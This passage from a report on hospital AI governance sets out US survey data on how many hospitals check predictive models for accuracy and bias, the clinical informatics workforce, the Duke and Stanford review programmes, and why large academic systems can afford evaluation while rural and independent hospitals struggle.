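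*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports somewhat lower figures from the same 2024 replies: 66% of hospitals evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, 53% evaluated them for bias and 53% monitored them. Its sample of 1,752 hospitals using predictive models was broader because it included those whose models run outside the record system. Of these hospitals, 47% did all three checks on most of their models, and 33% did none of the three on most of theirs. Applied to the 4,376 hospitals in the association's census, these results mean that about 1,100 used predictive models without doing any of the three checks on most of them.

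### Which hospitals check

The appendix to the federal brief splits the evaluation figures by type of hospital. The figures are unlabeled but consistent with the "all or most" figures above. Critical access hospitals are a separate federal category of mostly remote rural hospitals with no more than 25 beds.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
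|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 86% | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| All others | 80% | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% |
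| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Epic record system | 90% | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Other record systems | 50% | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Belonging to a health system matters more than size. In 2024, large hospitals were 9 percentage points ahead of small ones on checking AI for accuracy, while system members were 35 points ahead of independent hospitals, up from 22 points a year earlier. The system members' lead on checking for bias grew from 16 points to 31. Nearly all of the national improvement came from system members. The independent hospitals' figure fell from 44% to 41%, but this is not good evidence of a decline because only about 170 of them in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

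Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip evaluating AI partly because of cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

About two-thirds of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 without having evaluated most of it for accuracy belonged to health systems. Such hospitals made up about 22% of independent hospitals (37% × 59%) and 21% of system members (86% × 24%), but there are more than twice as many system members. Most independent hospitals had no predictive AI. Hospitals that used predictive AI without having evaluated most of it for bias made up 33% of system members and 26% of independent hospitals.

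In each of the two years, the for-profit hospitals reported the same figure for accuracy as for bias, possibly because a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals. A chain that evaluates a model once, centrally, and fills in a hundred questionnaires would be counted as a hundred hospitals that evaluate. Non-profit systems can do the same, since the question allows data from "your hospital or health system". Testing a model on a system's pooled patients is much better than not testing it, but it is not local validation at each hospital, and it would hide differences like those that Lyons and colleagues found between nine hospitals.

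### What counts as an evaluation

These surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. The association's questionnaire gives short examples, such as sensitivity for accuracy and equal false-positive rates across patient groups for bias. It has no questions about the quality of an evaluation, such as how many patients the hospital used, whether it ran a silent trial or whether the result changed anything. The survey would therefore record the Tufts analysis of 31,951 stays the same way as an afternoon spent looking at the vendor's dashboard.

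A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year needs about 12 years of records to test a sepsis alert well, yet 59% of the critical access hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated all or most of it for accuracy. Some could rely on a parent system's data, and some models predict more common events than sepsis, such as missed appointments. The rest of the hospitals probably tested on too few patients to learn much.

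In 2024 the association also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and let hospitals tick several answers.

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee or similar | 56% |
| A senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
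| None of these | 3% |

Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals named more than one of these, and 38% named four or five. They compare the arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That comparison holds only if each group does a different job. When five groups are accountable for the same evaluation, each may assume another has done it. The list also omits data scientists and statisticians, so it doesn't show whether anyone on a hospital's committee can extract the data and run the test.

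Nong had earlier interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-resourced hospitals in the country. She described the results in an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI few testing for bias* (2025). Oversight ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving machine learning to one person who decided what the centre would use. Leaders at only four of the 13 centres described considering equity when they reviewed a tool.

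Nong does not think her survey results point to major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality-improvement and legal staff who watch over clinical care. She worries more about scheduling and billing tools, where a wrong prediction can leave patients with less time with their doctor or send their debts to a collection agency sooner. These uses grew fastest between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The Epic sepsis model makes her reassurance about clinical tools harder to accept, because hospitals with quality and legal staff ran it for about three years before the Michigan study appeared. But the surveys record only missing checks, and nobody has shown how many patients those gaps have harmed.

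### Generative AI

The 2024 survey was the first to give national figures on generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used a language model built into the record system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on 2,203 hospitals that answered the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. Of these, 77% used generative AI, 69% used predictive AI and 81% used at least one of the two. The 77% includes tools that run outside the record system. The figure comparable to the 2024 survey's 31.5% is 61%, so use nearly doubled in a year, faster than hospitals had planned.

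The association changed its questions for 2025, so the drop in its figure for predictive AI, from 71% in 2024 to 69%, does not mean that use fell. Other surveys give different levels. A market-research firm that polled executives at 120 health systems put AI use at 59% in 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

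Everson and colleagues tested whether the hospitals with the most practice in evaluating predictive AI were also the first to adopt generative AI. A hospital's record system was a better predictor of adoption. Of the hospitals with Epic, 49% already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 16% of those with Oracle. The team then compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to within a year, adjusting for size, ownership and other differences. Hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals that did only one. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to have started. Everson and colleagues suggest that the thorough evaluators were waiting for better evidence, which is plausible, though a one-time survey cannot show motives. Many of the early adopters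 had only partial experience of checking predictive AI.

Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals evaluate their tools, so the latest national figures on evaluation are from 2024, before most hospitals had generative AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) has since added separate questions on predictive and generative AI to its questionnaire, including one on bias in generated text. It also asks whether hospitals use agents that complete tasks by themselves, and for what share of their tools they have information on development and testing. It still asks what share of its tools a hospital has evaluated, but not how.

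In the 2025 survey, hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16. If about 3,500 hospitals use AI, there are roughly 33,000 pairings of a hospital and a use to check, and some involve several tools. The most common use was note-writing, at 73% of hospitals, or about 3,200. The test of a note-writing tool described in the previous section took 110 hours of clinicians' time. If each of the 3,200 hospitals ran that test once, it would take about 350,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 200 full-time clinicians. Hospitals in the same system can share some of this work, but product updates add to it.

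### Counting the people who could do it

No country keeps a register of people who can evaluate clinical AI. Of the roles an evaluation needs, the clinical informatician's is the easiest to count, because US medical boards have certified physicians in clinical informatics since 2013. *Clinical informatics subspecialists* (2020) counted 2,018 physicians certified from 2013 to 2019 and found that the number of new certificates per year fell after 2016. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, gives an undated total of 2,501, and *A Quarter-Century of Online Informatics Education* (2024) puts the total at about 3,000. ABMS, the umbrella body for US medical boards, counted 1,020,705 physicians and specialists with an active certificate in June 2026. If 2,501 to 3,000 of them are clinical informaticians, that is roughly one in 410 to one in 340.

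Until 2025, physicians could qualify for the informatics certification examination through a two-year fellowship or through experience. For the experience route, the American Board of Preventive Medicine (ABPM), one of the two boards that run the certificate, required 36 months of informatics practice at ten or more hours a week, or a suitable graduate degree. The first four fellowships gained accreditation only in 2014, so most of the 2,018 physicians certified by 2019 must have qualified through experience.

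The boards meant this route to be temporary, but they extended it twice (Hersh, *Clinical Informatics Subspecialty Practice Pathway Extended for Three Additional Years*) before closing it after the 2025 application round. Practice after 30 June 2025 no longer counts. Physicians whom the board approved in 2025 may sit the examination until 2027, so the number of new certificates may not fall immediately. AMIA's *Hiring clinical informaticians* notes that other routes, such as fellowships without accreditation, have also closed to new applicants. From 2028, every new clinical informatician will have to come from an accredited fellowship.

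The fellowships are small and many of their places are empty. *Structure and Funding of Clinical Informatics Fellowships* (Patel, Chaise and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the directors of 54 programmes, of whom 41 replied. Those 41 programmes were accredited for 210 fellows but had 119, of whom 62 were in their first year. Only 16 programmes had filled all their first-year places, and three new ones had not yet recruited anyone.

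There were 59 accredited programmes when Patel and colleagues wrote. After the closure, the country would train about 90 clinical informaticians a year if the other programmes recruited at the same rate as the 41 that replied, and about 60 if they trained nobody. That is between a fifth and a third of the average of 288 a year that the boards certified from 2013 to 2019, though the early numbers were raised by physicians who had done the work for years and had been waiting for a certificate. If physicians work for 30 years after certification, a workforce of 2,500 will eventually lose about 83 a year to retirement, so the fellowships would do little more than replace the people who leave.

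Of the 210 accredited places, 91 were empty, so a shortage of accredited places is not what limits the number of fellows. Patel and colleagues point to money. Hospitals cannot bill insurers for a fellow's informatics work, and 17 of the 41 programmes received no administrative funding from outside their own clinical department. First-year fellows earned about $70,000 on average. Mid-career physicians could once qualify while keeping their jobs, but now they have to give them up for two years at trainee pay. There is a case for requiring a fellowship, because it gives everyone supervised training to a common standard, whereas ten hours a week of informatics could involve very different work from one hospital to another. But the requirement excludes most of the experienced doctors who already do this work without a certificate.

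### Informaticians per hospital

AMIA's 2,501 certified physicians amount to 0.57 for each of the 4,376 hospitals in the association's census. The higher estimate of 3,000 physicians would raise that to 0.69.

This count overstates how many people can check AI. Some of these physicians do not work in hospitals. The board accepted experience in industry, and one member of AMIA's physician leadership is a director at the record-system company Oracle Health. Many others spend most of their week treating patients. If every one of these physicians spent ten hours a week evaluating AI, the minimum the board once required for informatics as a whole, the country would have 625 full-time equivalents, or one for every seven hospitals.

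The certificate also covers much more than AI. Qualifying work included running record systems, leading IT projects and assessing technology needs, so a physician could earn it without testing a predictive model. Certified physicians are also unevenly spread. *Clinical informatics subspecialists* raises the possibility of regional disparities, and new fellows train mainly in large teaching centres.

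In other ways the ratio overstates the gap. Only physicians can hold the certificate, so the ratio leaves out the data scientists, statisticians and engineers who do most of the computing in an evaluation, along with nurses and pharmacists who work in informatics. It also leaves out doctors with relevant skills who never applied or did not qualify. ABPM told applicants that work as a researcher, subject expert or project champion did not reach the level it wanted, but people in those roles often judge whether an alert is useful on the ward. About 70% of hospitals also belong to a system, where one team can serve many sites.

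Course completions suggest that a wider pool of people has some grounding in informatics, though only at an introductory level. By early 2024, 3,253 people had completed Oregon Health & Science University's version of 10x10, an introductory informatics course offered through AMIA. ABPM counted that course as at most three of the 36 months it required.

The ratio can therefore show only that clinical informaticians are scarce, not how many hospitals have nobody able to evaluate a model. Counting those hospitals would require asking each one who extracts the data, who runs the analysis and how many hours they have for it. The association's questionnaire does not include these questions.

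### The United Kingdom and other countries

The NHS relies more on clinical scientists, who work in fields such as medical physics, genomics and computing and are not doctors. They normally enter through the three-year Scientist Training Programme, and some go on to Higher Specialist Scientist Training, which prepares them for consultant posts. The Topol Review, a 2019 report on preparing NHS staff for digital technology, recommended expanding the higher programme and building an attractive career for bioinformaticians. *Clinical scientist in clinical bioinformatics* concluded from freedom of information requests that the recommendation had had little tangible impact.

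From 2018 to 2025 the NHS in England and Wales advertised 22 higher training posts in the bioinformatics specialisms. Trainees took up 19 of them, and 10 of those trainees left. The entry programme did better, though its numbers are small:

| Entry programme, 2018 to 2025 | Places advertised | Taken up | Trainees who left | Employed in the NHS afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic bioinformatics | 114 | 107 | 8 | 60 |
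| Scientific computing | 59 | 46 | 2 | 15 |

Scientific computing specialists are the closest match for AI evaluation work, and the NHS gained 15 of them in eight years. Recent entrants are still in training, so more will follow, and 15 out of 46 is not a retention rate. Clinical informatics had 33 advertised places over the same period, or about four a year. Genomics was the largest of the three specialties, but its scientists mostly analyse DNA sequences, and few will ever test AI tools such as sepsis alerts.

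These figures cover training places rather than vacant hospital posts, but they may point to different problems in the two countries. In the United States, 43% of accredited fellowship places in the responding programmes were vacant. The NHS filled most of its places but offered very few. More than half of its higher trainees in bioinformatics then left, which suggests that adding places at that level would not be enough unless they led to jobs that people want.

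Even a rough count of specialists is difficult in countries that don't certify physicians in clinical informatics. *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists* reports that the United Kingdom and Canada offer postgraduate courses in informatics but have no national board certificate for physicians, and that few European countries certify them formally. British hospitals have doctors who lead informatics work without a certificate, but its absence leaves hospitals with no standard way to recognise a qualified applicant and health ministries with no list of specialists to count.

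The evidence is even thinner for middle-income countries. In Brazil, the national society for health informatics has offered a professional certificate since 2011, and universities teach the subject up to doctoral level. But the country's medical boards do not recognise the field, and most of the courses are in major cities.

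## Why are the largest academic health systems ahead?

An academic health system is a group of hospitals and clinics joined to a medical school, with its own research staff. Duke Health and Stanford Health Care, both academic health systems, run two of the best-documented programmes for checking AI. Systems of this size can spread the cost of an evaluation team over many patients, and their medical schools already employ many of the experts the team needs. But the national survey's published tables do not separate the effect of having a medical school from the effect of belonging to a health system.

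### Duke's register of algorithms

Duke Health, in North Carolina, separates building AI tools from approving them. Its innovation institute asks staff for ideas and builds the ones it selects. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2024) reported more than 740 proposals and more than 90 projects, only some of which involved AI. In *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), who all work at the institute, count over 15 AI tools that it has built and put into use at Duke.

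A separate programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, handles approval and is run jointly by the medical school and the health system. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, anyone with an electronic algorithm that may affect patient care must register it. The rule covers both models that learned from data and formulas that clinicians wrote from experience and the research literature. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the programme covered 52 models when its founders first described it. Some of those may have been simple clinical formulas, so there may have been fewer than 52 AI tools.

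At Duke, an AI tool has to pass a checkpoint before each new phase, whether Duke built it or bought it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes a development phase, in which the team measures accuracy on past patients, followed by a silent evaluation on live data, a demonstration, and deployment. Since 2025, every request for new technology has also gone through a single intake, with extra oversight if it involves AI, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025).

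After deployment, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom directs the Duke programme, describe what happens when someone marks an incident report as involving AI. A clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI programme join the two owners in the hospital's ordinary safety investigation. The reviewer records the event's severity, root cause and potential harm, and the owners fix the problem. Dashboards count events by severity, tool and location. Complaints that don't involve safety, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day, go on a separate list.

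Duke's medical school supplies much of the leadership of the ABCDS Oversight Committee. According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, the co-chairs are the school's vice dean for data science and a physician who heads quality in the health system's technology department. The committee also draws on staff from across the university. Duke Health's web page on the programme gives no headcount or budget.

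### Stanford's assessments

Stanford is more open about its workload. Its health system puts every proposed AI tool through an assessment called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable models". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment step by step.

Stage 1 assesses whether the tool is worth having. A coordinator from the health system's data science team meets the people who proposed it. Specialists then draw the workflow, project the costs with the finance department, and estimate the benefit with a simulation that combines the model's accuracy with the number of patients staff can attend to. The simulation would catch the problem in the earlier example, where a response team got 200 alerts but could assess only 120 patients. Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* explains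 that they look especially for differences in what these groups expect from the tool.

In Stage 2 the team plans how to connect the tool to Stanford's own records and test it on them, and names a clinical representative, a budget owner and a technical owner. Stage 3 sets out a silent trial, a live evaluation that may randomise who gets the tool, and a monitoring plan that can include the performance level at which Stanford would retrain the model. A committee of leaders from the health system and the medical school meets monthly to read the reports and decide which tools get staff and money.

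By 2024 the team had completed Stage 1 for six tools and all three stages for one.

| Proposed tool | Patients a year | Would it cover its own costs? | Went ahead by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | No |
| Identifying sepsis that begins in hospital | 2,700 | No | No |
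| Screening for peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | No |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | No | No |

Poor accuracy alone was never the reason given for holding a tool back. The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer tool required full-time nurses to call patients but covered only breast cancer, lung cancer and lymphoma. Callahan and colleagues note that adding other cancers could change the result. The sepsis project would have needed a subsidy because the expected cost of the cases the tool would miss was too high relative to the benefit of those it would catch. The calcium tool could pay for itself, but assessors asked who would be responsible for acting on the scores.

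Both tools that went ahead were expected to cover their costs. The larger one deals with documentation and billing, and the ethics reviewers warned that it could raise patients' bills. Stanford does not require a tool to pay for itself, but someone must agree to fund a tool that doesn't.

The data science team had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, with two under way at any time, so each assessment would take about two months. Each of the three stages counts as a separate assessment, so the team could take at most four tools a year through all three, which fits its goal of three to five deployments. At that pace, it would need more than two years to cover the nine or so uses of AI that the average hospital with AI reported in 2025.

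Stanford has already had to shorten the process. When staff wanted to use GPT-4, a language model, to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics review, skipping the simulation and financial projection so that a pilot could begin.

Another large health system reports similarly small numbers. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* lists ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The system uses "retirement" only for tools it no longer needs and has a separate category for tools it removes because of errors, so the two retirements are not evidence that reviewers caught bad tools.

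### What the work costs

Few health systems publish what it costs them to build or check a model. The available figures measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $220,000 | 2017 | Implementing one model at one institution | Sendak and colleagues |
| Nearly $40 million | 2024 | Repeating that work for the same model across all US hospitals | Sendak and colleagues |
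| Over $200,000 | 2024 | Integrating one model into a clinical workflow | Callahan and colleagues |
| 1 to 1.5 times the yearly savings | 2024 | One-time cost of implementing AI, from a study that the Duke team disputes | Sendak and colleagues |
| About two months | 2024 | One assessment at Stanford, in elapsed time | Callahan and colleagues |

The first estimate comes from a Duke paper about a model that predicts the progression of chronic kidney disease. Callahan and colleagues took their figure from earlier work, and it is so close to Duke's that it may be the same estimate. If so, the usual estimate of $200,000 or more is based on one model at one institution nine years ago.

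The national figure of $40 million is also hard to reconcile with the local one of $220,000 per installation. It would pay for about 180 installations, but the country has about 4,400 acute care hospitals, and one installation at each would cost more than $960 million. The national figure makes sense only if one installation serves many hospitals or later ones cost far less. But Sendak and colleagues themselves argue that copying a model to a new site saves little, because each hospital has customised its record system and staff have to clean and match the data again.

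They also reject the claim that AI costs no more than 1.5 times what it saves in a year, and point out that many hospitals lost money on electronic records after similar forecasts. Neither paper estimates the cost of monitoring, so a hospital that budgets $220,000 for a tool would have to guess how much it will spend each year on checking the tool.

### Why large systems can afford it

Most of this spending is the same however many patients the tool serves. Duke has about 67,000 inpatient admissions a year. If it spent $220,000 to implement a model, that would be about $3.30 per admission in the first year. The same model would cost a hospital with 1,000 admissions $220 each. The small hospital would also learn less from the same spending, because it has too few cases to test the model precisely.

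Stanford's decisions show the same effect. In a hospital a tenth of Stanford's size, the screening tool for arterial disease would reach about 140 patients a year, roughly as many as the heart attack tool that Stanford turned down because it would reach too few patients. A small hospital that applied Stanford's reasoning would turn down most of the tools Stanford approves.

Large systems also spread costs over many tools. Stanford built software called DEPLOYR that feeds live data from the patient record to a model, shows the result to clinicians or hides it, and tracks the model's performance. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. Each new model could use the same connection to the record, while a hospital testing its first model has to pay for that connection in addition to the test.

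Research staff save the hospital money too. Of the Stanford paper's 24 authors, 12 list only university posts, in departments including emergency medicine, computer science and law. Authorship doesn't show how many hours each person worked on the project, and some of those university doctors also treat Stanford's patients. But an independent hospital that wanted a lawyer, an ethicist and a computer scientist to look at a sepsis alert would have to hire them or pay consultants. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that even their work with the finance department may be harder to arrange elsewhere. The simulation is the only part of the process that exists as software. Other hospitals can get the rest as playbooks and interview guides, but still need people to carry it out.

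Money from outside patient care matters because many useful tools lose money. Most US hospitals earn at least part of their income by charging for each service, so a tool that prevents a complication can reduce what they bill. Sendak and colleagues think that under such payment, the only tools that consistently bring in money are those that help run the hospital, for example by moving patients through the emergency department faster. Tools that predict sepsis or HIV infection do so only when an insurer rewards the hospital for keeping patients well. A rich system can subsidise a safety tool with other income. Duke has donors, and a private foundation, the Duke Endowment, paid for the white paper by Joyce and colleagues. Duke can also sell what it builds. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2026) is licensing Scout, an AI assistant that searches and summarises patient records, to other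 health systems. These examples show that Duke has money from outside patient care, but not how much of it pays for checking AI.

The evidence that large systems get more data and documentation out of vendors is weaker. They bring more business, and if they can build a model themselves, they can reject a poor offer. They also meet vendors' senior staff. Epic's vice president for research and development attended the 2025 workshop behind the white paper by Joyce and colleagues, along with people from Duke, Mass General Brigham and the University of California's health system. But such contact doesn't necessarily give large systems bargaining power, and none of these accounts compares the documents that large and small customers receive. Vendors also approach Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest. Its chief medical officer for virtual care told Axios, in *Hospitals size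 up ways to ensure their AI works*, that he had received emails from 22 AI companies in one day and didn't know whether anyone had validated their products.

Salaries and colleagues probably help academic systems recruit, but the evidence is indirect. Specialists are scarce, according to KFF Health News reporting summarized by Kobus (2025) in *Experts*, so the employers with the most to offer should get more of them. Academic systems can offer a university post, publications and a team to learn from. They also train most of the new physicians in clinical informatics, who may stay where they trained. Testing this explanation would require following data scientists and informaticians from job to job, or comparing pay at academic and other health systems. The cost figures and the staffing of the Stanford programme are better evidence of why large academic systems are ahead, and they would favour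 those systems even if every hospital paid the same.

### Rural, independent and safety-net hospitals

Brian Whitacre, an economist at Oklahoma State University, used the same national survey to study rural hospitals. *Closing the AI divide* (Oklahoma State University, 2026) reports that about half of rural hospitals use AI, compared with over 80% of urban ones. Rural hospitals were more likely to use it if they belonged to a larger system or were doing well financially, and much less likely if they were small and independent or in financial trouble. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Whitacre wants investment in hospitals that lack the funds to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

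These preliminary results come from a paper still under peer review, and they cover the use of AI rather than its evaluation. Because the data come from the 2023 survey and capture only one point in time, Whitacre cannot yet tell whether AI improves a rural hospital's finances or whether only hospitals with money buy it. He plans to interview administrators and follow hospitals for several years.

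Mercy Hospital in Ada, Oklahoma, illustrates how a rural hospital could rely on its parent system to check its AI without employing a data scientist itself. The hospital uses AI to read CT scans and X-rays for urgent findings, suggest diagnoses and record patient information. Its chief medical officer, Benjamin Lynch, told the university that Mercy's data scientists and health professionals vet every tool before, during and after its introduction, and that an independent rural hospital might not have those resources. This is the hospital's own account, and it doesn't include figures on how well the tools perform there.

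Distance from a city seems to matter separately. Nicole Summers-Gabr, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that hospitals in counties not next to a metropolitan area are less likely to adopt AI, according to Arkansas Business. She suggests that, unlike a small community beside a city, a remote one cannot use the city's resources.

Remote hospitals are often short of clinicians as well as analysts. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that about 66% of the areas the US government designates as short of primary care were rural in March 2025. Cochran-McClain of the National Rural Health Association told the outlet that AI could help clinicians make decisions where they have few colleagues to consult. But the same shortage leaves nobody free to read charts and check an AI tool's labels. A doctor with no specialist to ask is also less likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

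The Health AI Partnership, a network that Duke's innovation institute launched in 2021, conducted 85 interviews with clinical, technical and operational leaders at nearly a dozen US health systems. Sendak and colleagues conclude from this work that a system needs a central AI team and a formal way to make decisions, and that academic centres with experience of building AI are furthest ahead. They add that large systems without AI experts tend to rely on what their record vendor supplies. Even a large, well-funded system can therefore be unable to question the vendor's figures.

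The interviews covered few organisations, and a health system that joins such a partnership is probably more interested in AI than most. The interviews are therefore useful for learning how the work gets done, but not for estimating how many hospitals can do it. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes how the partnership has since turned to community health centres and other safety-net providers, which treat many poor or uninsured patients.

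A hospital that serves poor patients can still have AI expertise. Parkland, the public safety-net hospital in Dallas, is linked to an innovation centre that used AI to group its patients by need and design a clinical programme for each group. Parkland also employs its own data scientists. But it is a very large hospital and a medical school trains doctors there, so its example is weak evidence that a small safety-net hospital could do the same.

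### Could any health system do it?

Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said at a conference in Las Vegas in late 2024 that he knew of no US health system "capable of doing the validation that's needed", Axios reported. He repeated the point at an FDA panel on AI, where he said he had "looked far and wide".

If he meant testing one algorithm on local patients, he was wrong. The University of Michigan had done that for Epic's sepsis model by 2021, and other systems have done it since.

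But Califf said a hospital has to validate AI in the situation in which it is used, and he and his co-authors had just written in a medical journal about the need to keep monitoring it afterwards. By that standard he had a strong case. The sepsis studies each covered one vendor's product and did not show whether patients did better. Stanford's unusually well-staffed team had taken one tool through all three stages, but Stage 3 produced a plan for evaluation rather than results. Duke had 52 models on its register, but a model can be registered without anyone measuring its effect on patients. None of these programmes had published evidence that it continuously checked every tool in use against patients' outcomes.

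The published counterexamples to Califf's claim come from systems with strong academic ties, so they don't show whether other systems can do the same. Some non-academic systems do have a review process. Bryan Health, a community system in Nebraska, sends each proposed tool to a working group that decides whether it needs full review. Five groups, covering clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality, and data analytics, have each written a 12-question assessment. These assessments can reveal that a tool has no owner or has a security flaw, but they cannot replace testing the tool on patients. Joyce and colleagues report that Bryan was still working out how to oversee tools after deployment.

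At Sanford, a governance committee vets each new product and a data analytics team validates it internally. The system's chief medical officer for virtual care called this very resource-intensive and said that Sanford still relied on outside studies. He doubted that smaller systems could sustain this work.

Published studies probably exaggerate the academic lead. A university researcher who validates a sepsis model publishes a paper, while an analyst who does the same work at a community system may write a memo for a committee. Nobody can tell from the medical literature how many such memos exist. The opposite error is also possible, because a hospital can tell a journalist that it validates every tool without showing anyone the analysis.

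### Who builds the "self-developed" models?

The national survey suggests that the ability to build models, at least, is widespread. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 54% reported self-developed models in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Fierce Healthcare reported that Paige Nong's team found local evaluation to be more common in hospitals with self-developed models, and that the team attributed this to the overlap between the skills needed to build models and to evaluate them.

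The breakdown by type of hospital suggests a different reading of the 50%.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Self-developed models, 2023 | Self-developed models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a health system | 58% | 55% |
| Independent | 30% | 23% |
| Critical access | 44% | 44% |
| 400 beds or more | 54% | 53% |
| Under 100 beds | 49% | 46% |
| For-profit | 83% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 53% | 54% |

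Among critical access hospitals that used predictive AI, 44% reported having a self-developed model. A hospital with 25 beds is unlikely to have built its own, so most of them probably counted a model that their parent system built. Independent hospitals have no parent system, and only 23% of those using predictive AI reported self-developed models. Since 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, about 9% of all independent hospitals reported self-developed models, compared with about 47% of system members.

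The question also covers both traditional statistical formulas and machine learning, so a simple readmission score written by a hospital's analyst qualifies. The for-profit figure fell from 83% to 43% in a year, more likely because one or two chains changed how they answered than because hundreds of hospitals stopped using their models.

The 50% therefore counts hospitals that use a model built somewhere in their organisation. The number of teams able to build one is much smaller and cannot be determined from the survey. Still, this work does not appear to be limited to academic centres. About 35% of all US hospitals used a self-developed model in 2024, and many of them belonged to systems without a medical school.

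### Size, medical school, parent system or record vendor

Sendak and colleagues argue that academic status, not size, drives the use of AI. They also argue that use is highly concentrated in academic centres, which account for 35% of US hospital admissions. The survey does not support this second claim for predictive AI in general, because most hospitals used it in 2024, including most of those with fewer than 100 beds. The claim may hold for more advanced tools, or for the years before the survey covered predictive AI.

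The table below gives the gaps between different kinds of hospital in the 2024 replies, in percentage points. The last two columns include only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Comparison | Uses predictive AI | Checked most models for accuracy | Has self-developed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more, against under 100 | 37 | 9 | 7 |
| System member, against independent | 49 | 35 | 32 |
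| Epic record system, against others | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Urban, against rural | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Academic, against non-academic | not published | not published | not published |

A hospital's size predicts whether it has predictive AI much better than whether it checks that AI. Above 100 beds, size makes almost no difference to checking. 75% of medium-sized hospitals had checked most of their models for accuracy, compared with 74% of the largest. The largest hospitals reported slightly more monitoring, at 65% compared with 61% of medium-sized ones. If only the biggest centres could evaluate AI, we would expect a much wider gap between the two groups. The large academic centres may still do better checks, but the survey does not measure quality.

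System membership has the strongest evidence of an effect of its own, and it shows the widest gap in every column. Nong's team also found more local evaluation in system members and in hospitals with higher operating margins. Whitacre found more use of AI in system members among rural hospitals alone, so location cannot explain his result. Membership could plausibly have this effect by giving hospitals access to a central team, like the one that serves Mercy's hospital in Ada. However, the survey findings are not fully independent, because they all come from the same annual survey. A system that answers once for all its members will also widen the gap.

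System membership may partly be a proxy for money. Hospitals that systems want to own may already have had better finances or more modern records than those that stayed independent. Following hospitals that join a system, and comparing them with similar ones that don't, would help separate the effect of membership from these earlier advantages. If a hospital's checking of AI tools improved soon after it joined, the improvement could be attributed to the parent system.

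The effect of the record vendor is harder to separate from that of the parent system, because large systems often buy Epic for all their hospitals. Epic supplies many ready-made models, which directly raises the use of AI, and now advises customers to validate its sepsis model locally. Either could explain why its customers check models more. The published tables do not divide system members by vendor, so readers cannot compare Epic and non-Epic hospitals in the same kind of system.

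The tables have no figures for academic status, but the analysts know which hospitals teach because they use teaching status to weight the replies. They could therefore compare academic and non-academic systems of similar size and with the same record vendor without a new survey. Someone would also have to read the evaluations to learn whether academic systems do better ones, and not just more of them.

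## What do clinicians need to learn to take part in validation?

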